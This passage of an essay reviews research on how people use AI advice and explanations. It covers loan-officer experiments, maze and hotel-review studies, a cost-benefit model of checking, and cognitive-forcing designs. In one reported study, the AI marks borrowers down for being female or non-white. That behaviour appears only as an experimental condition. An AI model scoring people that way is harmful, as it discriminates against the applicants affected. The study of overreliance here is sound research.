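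Mei and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about how they make decisions. People who tend to leave decisions to others ("buckpassing") asked for the AI's verdict more often but spent less time on its explanations. People who tend to gather and weigh information carefully spent more time on them. Counting how often people press "Why?" therefore overstates how much they scrutinise the answer. Because everyone read the same story about the pamphlet, the study can't show whether higher stakes make people ask more.

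In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) varied what participants stood to gain. They acted as loan officers for a private American lender and reviewed requests for $10,000 from unemployed borrowers. The requests were real, and under Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the lender would act on the answers of randomly selected participants. The study had 2,512 participants (Rand, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2026). In each pair of borrowers, the AI put one's chance of defaulting below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

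Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others earned $1 if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*. About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

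When the explanation revealed that the AI had marked a borrower down for being female or non-white, participants were more likely to override the AI, which put a repayment bonus at risk. Someone who never opened the explanation could follow the profitable recommendation without knowing that it was discriminatory. Chan calls this wilful ignorance, and one comparison supports that reading: when the borrowers' race and gender were replaced with arbitrary details, people with a repayment bonus avoided explanations barely more than others did. Other participants could pay to cut the loan officers' bonuses, and they punished loan officers about 50% more heavily for choosing not to know, though it is unclear from the summary whom these officers were compared with.

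The borrowers had $10,000 at stake whichever bonus the participant received. Only the participant's own stake changed, by at most a dollar, and that change increased demand for the verdict but reduced demand for the reasons. The woman with the mole has no such motive to avoid the reasons, because only she would be hurt if the app wrongly called the mole harmless. An insurance clerk who uses the same app to refuse claims might prefer not to know how it works.

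People can be reluctant to hear reasons even when no money is involved. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, had people read about an AI's decision in either a moral dilemma, where someone must choose who comes to harm, or a matched neutral case. Most people asked for an explanation when they could. But the moral cases made them more anxious and more eager to protect their existing views. People with this defensive motive asked less often, especially when the AI had decided against their own judgement. People who were curious or wanted to be accurate asked more often. This complicates the earlier finding that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. Disagreement may prompt people to examine the reasoning or to avoid it, depending on whether they want the right answer or want to keep their opinion.

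People may also misjudge what an explanation is worth to them. In a second experiment by Chan, which did not involve fairness, participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high risk and said what they would pay to learn whether the borrower's two-year employment gap was the reason. They were then told, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason for the label, participants could now tell that the AI had misread it. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only among participants who had this reasoning explained to them.

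The same thing could happen with a mole. Suppose the app shows "melanoma", but the woman knows the dark patch is dried blood from a scratch. An outline of what the app reacted to would show her whether the blood caused that result. But because she already knows about the scratch, she may feel she doesn't need the outline.

### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people often decide whether to engage with an AI's explanation by weighing the effort against the benefits. They suspected that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because they didn't make checking much easier. Many researchers at the time instead blamed overreliance on biases that explanations had failed to correct.

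Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The AI named an exit, and in some conditions it also highlighted a path to it. This explanation reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where tracing a highlighted path takes much less effort than finding one. It made no clear difference in easy mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. Explanations that were harder to read helped less. In one study that varied the payment, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

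The inequality $q\,d\,L > c$ from the discussion of stakes is a simple version of this idea. Checking is worthwhile if the believed chance of an error ($q$), times the chance of catching it ($d$), times the loss it would cause ($L$), exceeds the cost of the check ($c$). The table applies the inequality to invented cases. Its last column gives $c/(qd)$, the loss above which checking is worthwhile.

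| | $q$ | $d$ | $L$ | $c$ | $qdL$ | Worth checking? | Loss above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict, low stakes | 0.10 | 0.8 | $5 | $0.50 | $0.40 | No | $6.25 |
| Bare verdict, higher stakes | 0.10 | 0.8 | $20 | $0.50 | $1.60 | Yes | $6.25 |
| Explanation makes checking cheaper | 0.10 | 0.8 | $5 | $0.20 | $0.40 | Yes | $2.50 |
| Explanation also reassures her | 0.02 | 0.8 | $5 | $0.20 | $0.08 | No | $12.50 |
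| Bare verdict, but she can't spot errors | 0.10 | 0.05 | $20 | $0.50 | $0.10 | No | $100 |

An explanation that makes an answer easier to check can lead users to check less. If an error would cost the user $10, she would check the bare verdict, because the check would cost 50 cents and she would expect it to save her 80. With the reassuring explanation, the check would cost only 20 cents, but she would put the chance of error at 2% instead of 10%. She would then expect the check to save her only 16 cents, so she would skip it. She would be right to skip it if the explanation were good evidence that the error rate had fallen to 2%. But if the AI writes equally good explanations for its wrong answers, the chance of error is still 10%, and she has skipped a 20-cent check worth 80 cents.

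Higher stakes have little effect on the user in the last row, because she has only a 5% chance of recognising an error. An explanation that let her recognise half of the errors would lower the loss at which checking is worthwhile from $100 to $10, so with $20 at stake she would have good reason to check. Stakes and explanations reinforce each other most in cases like this, where the user has enough at stake to want to check but needs an explanation to do it effectively.

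The formula leaves out the harm a bad check can do. In the earlier example of 100 moles, a user's doubts led her to overrule 6 wrong verdicts but also 18 right ones. If overruling a right verdict is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, acting on her doubts would do more harm than good, even if checking took no effort. People also don't necessarily make this calculation well. Chan's participants offered less for an explanation when it could have been more informative.

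Stakes also affect whether an explanation is worth having. Khanna and colleagues report that clinical reasons raised medical students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong, even though the students had an incentive to diagnose correctly. If every misdiagnosis did equal harm, the reasons would help on balance if the AI was right more than about 52% of the time. If a misdiagnosis did ten times as much harm in the cases the AI got wrong, that threshold would rise to about 91%.

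The formula fits the puzzle and film experiments. Participants could check at least some of the AI's answers, for example by following a line through a maze, and incentives led them to reject more of its mistakes. A stricter test of the formula would use a task in which lay people can barely recognise mistakes.

### Bonuses and highlighted words

Telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones is such a task. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) borrowed much of their design from Schemmer and colleagues and added financial pressure. The AI was again wrong about half of the 16 reviews. One group worked for fixed pay, while the other started with a possible bonus and lost money for mistakes. Each mistake cost them 80 cents of a $2 bonus in a high-stakes block of eight reviews, and 10 cents of a $1 bonus in a low-stakes block.

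Of the 161 people in the analysis, 85 saw only the AI's prediction, and the other 76 also saw highlighting on the words that influenced it. Haduong and Smith measured how often people corrected their mistakes after right advice (RAIR) and how often they kept their right answers after wrong advice (RSR). They concluded that people used advice more appropriately when the stakes were high, with or without an explanation. The table compares the groups who could lose a bonus with those on fixed pay.

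| | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only, high stakes | Higher (p = 0.008) | No clear difference (p = 0.995) |
| Prediction only, low stakes | No clear difference (p = 0.530) | Lower (p = 0.013) |
| With highlighted words, high stakes | No clear difference (p = 0.553) | Lower, with no significant result reported |
| With highlighted words, low stakes | No clear difference (p = 0.261) | Lower (p = 0.009) |

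Of these eight comparisons, one shows a statistically significant improvement and two show a significant decline. None would remain significant under a common correction for multiple testing, which would require p to be below about 0.006. Concluding that high stakes worked better than low stakes would also require comparing the two directly, but the reported tests compare each with fixed pay.

The effect sizes are also hard to interpret. In the regression tables, the average RSR is between about 0.07 and 0.10. If RSR was calculated as defined, people gave up at least nine in ten of their right answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them. Yet they changed only 12 to 16% of all their answers after seeing the advice, so the researchers may have used a different denominator.

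People who could lose a bonus did not make better decisions, although the paper's subtitle says that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decision making. Both payment groups got 48 or 49% of the reviews right, with or without highlighting, which is about what chance would give. Several participants admitted to guessing. In the formula, $d$ was close to zero, so a larger loss gave them little reason to check.

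The highlighting did not give participants a way to check the AI's answer either. In one review, it marked the word "is" as a sign that the review was genuine. Mercier would expect such a poor reason to put people off, and two participants did say they distrusted the AI, particularly when it highlighted nonsensical words. But a strange highlight does little to help readers judge whether the review is fake. Haduong and Smith cite earlier work by Jiang and colleagues in which explanations failed to help people who were too uncertain.

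The high-stakes bonus may also have been a weaker incentive than it looks, because three mistakes were enough to wipe it out. Someone who guessed on all eight reviews would make at least three mistakes about 86% of the time. Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't tell when the bonus was gone, but anyone who knew they were guessing could expect to lose all of it.

A 2025 revision reached a less favourable conclusion. Haduong and Smith recruited 302 people and combined explanations with financial and time pressure. Reliance mostly got worse. In the revised analysis of RSR, explanations and pressure were both statistically significant predictors, although the text mentions only explanations. But that analysis uses a single term for both kinds of pressure, so it can't isolate the effect of financial pressure. By the formula, the two pressures should work against each other, because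 a possible loss makes checking more valuable while a deadline leaves less time for it.

The first version already contained a hint of the later result. When Haduong and Smith pooled all 161 people, those who could lose a bonus resisted wrong advice significantly less than those on fixed pay (their RSR was 0.03 lower, p < 0.05). Explanations had no detectable effect. The analysis estimated the effects of payment and explanations separately, so it did not test whether explanations change the effect of stakes.

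People with money at stake may give in to wrong advice more easily because, if they can't judge a review themselves, they may see the AI as their best chance of keeping the bonus. Without highlighting, people who could lose a bonus changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the advice, while people on fixed pay changed 11.6%. With highlighting, the figures were 11.5% and 12.6%, so the evidence for this explanation is thin. Marcoccia and colleagues found the opposite with questions about films, where participants could draw on their own memories. Stakes made them ask the AI less often.

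### Making people think first

A designer who can't raise the stakes or supply a good explanation can still use cognitive forcing to make an AI's advice harder to accept without thought. This means making users think before they see the advice or act on it. The mole app might ask the woman for her own opinion before showing its verdict, wait half a minute before showing it, or show it only if she requests it.

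Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested these three approaches with 199 people, who chose substitute ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. People followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often with cognitive forcing than when they saw only a suggestion and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so people may stop using an app that adopts those designs.

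The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy thinking hard, the same kind of people who were already better at rejecting the AI's mistakes in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Buckpassers may need forcing most, but a delay can't make them use the time to think.

Forcing a check is worthwhile when the average saving, $qdL$, exceeds $c$, which the user bears on every verdict, right or wrong. In the first row of the table, a forced check leaves her 10 cents worse off on average. With $20 at stake, she gains $1.10, but if she has only a 5% chance of spotting an error, she loses 40 cents at that same stake. By this reckoning, designers should save forcing for serious decisions in which users know enough to catch some mistakes.

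The hotel-review experiments illustrate the last case. Every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's prediction, which is a form of cognitive forcing, and they still did no better than chance. The food-myth study resembles the design in which advice appears only on request. People ignored the AI on most statements and so avoided many of its errors, but when they asked and the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 23% of the time. Having to ask may limit how often people see bad advice without making them better at recognising it.

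Haduong and Smith describe two later studies of delays. In the first, by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), a pause before the AI's advice reduced anchoring, which is giving too much weight to whatever information comes first. In the second, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had lay people diagnose imaginary aliens from lists of symptoms, sometimes under time pressure. Slowing down the people who relied on the AI too much could improve their performance. That suggests aiming the delay at those users, but an app can't identify them from a single verdict.

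An AI can also prompt people to think without giving them an answer to copy. Knowledge at Wharton reports a comparison between an AI that told players of a game what to do and one that prompted them to slow down and think. Players did better with either kind of help than with no AI. Direct advice improved the immediate decision more, but the prompts also led to stronger play in the moves that followed. The comparison doesn't show how players would handle a wrong answer, because the prompts contained no answer to accept or reject.

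A well-chosen question might help the woman with the mole more than a delay would. If the app asked "Has it changed in the past year?" before giving its verdict, she would have to recall the growth, which a half-minute wait at a blank screen might not prompt her to do.
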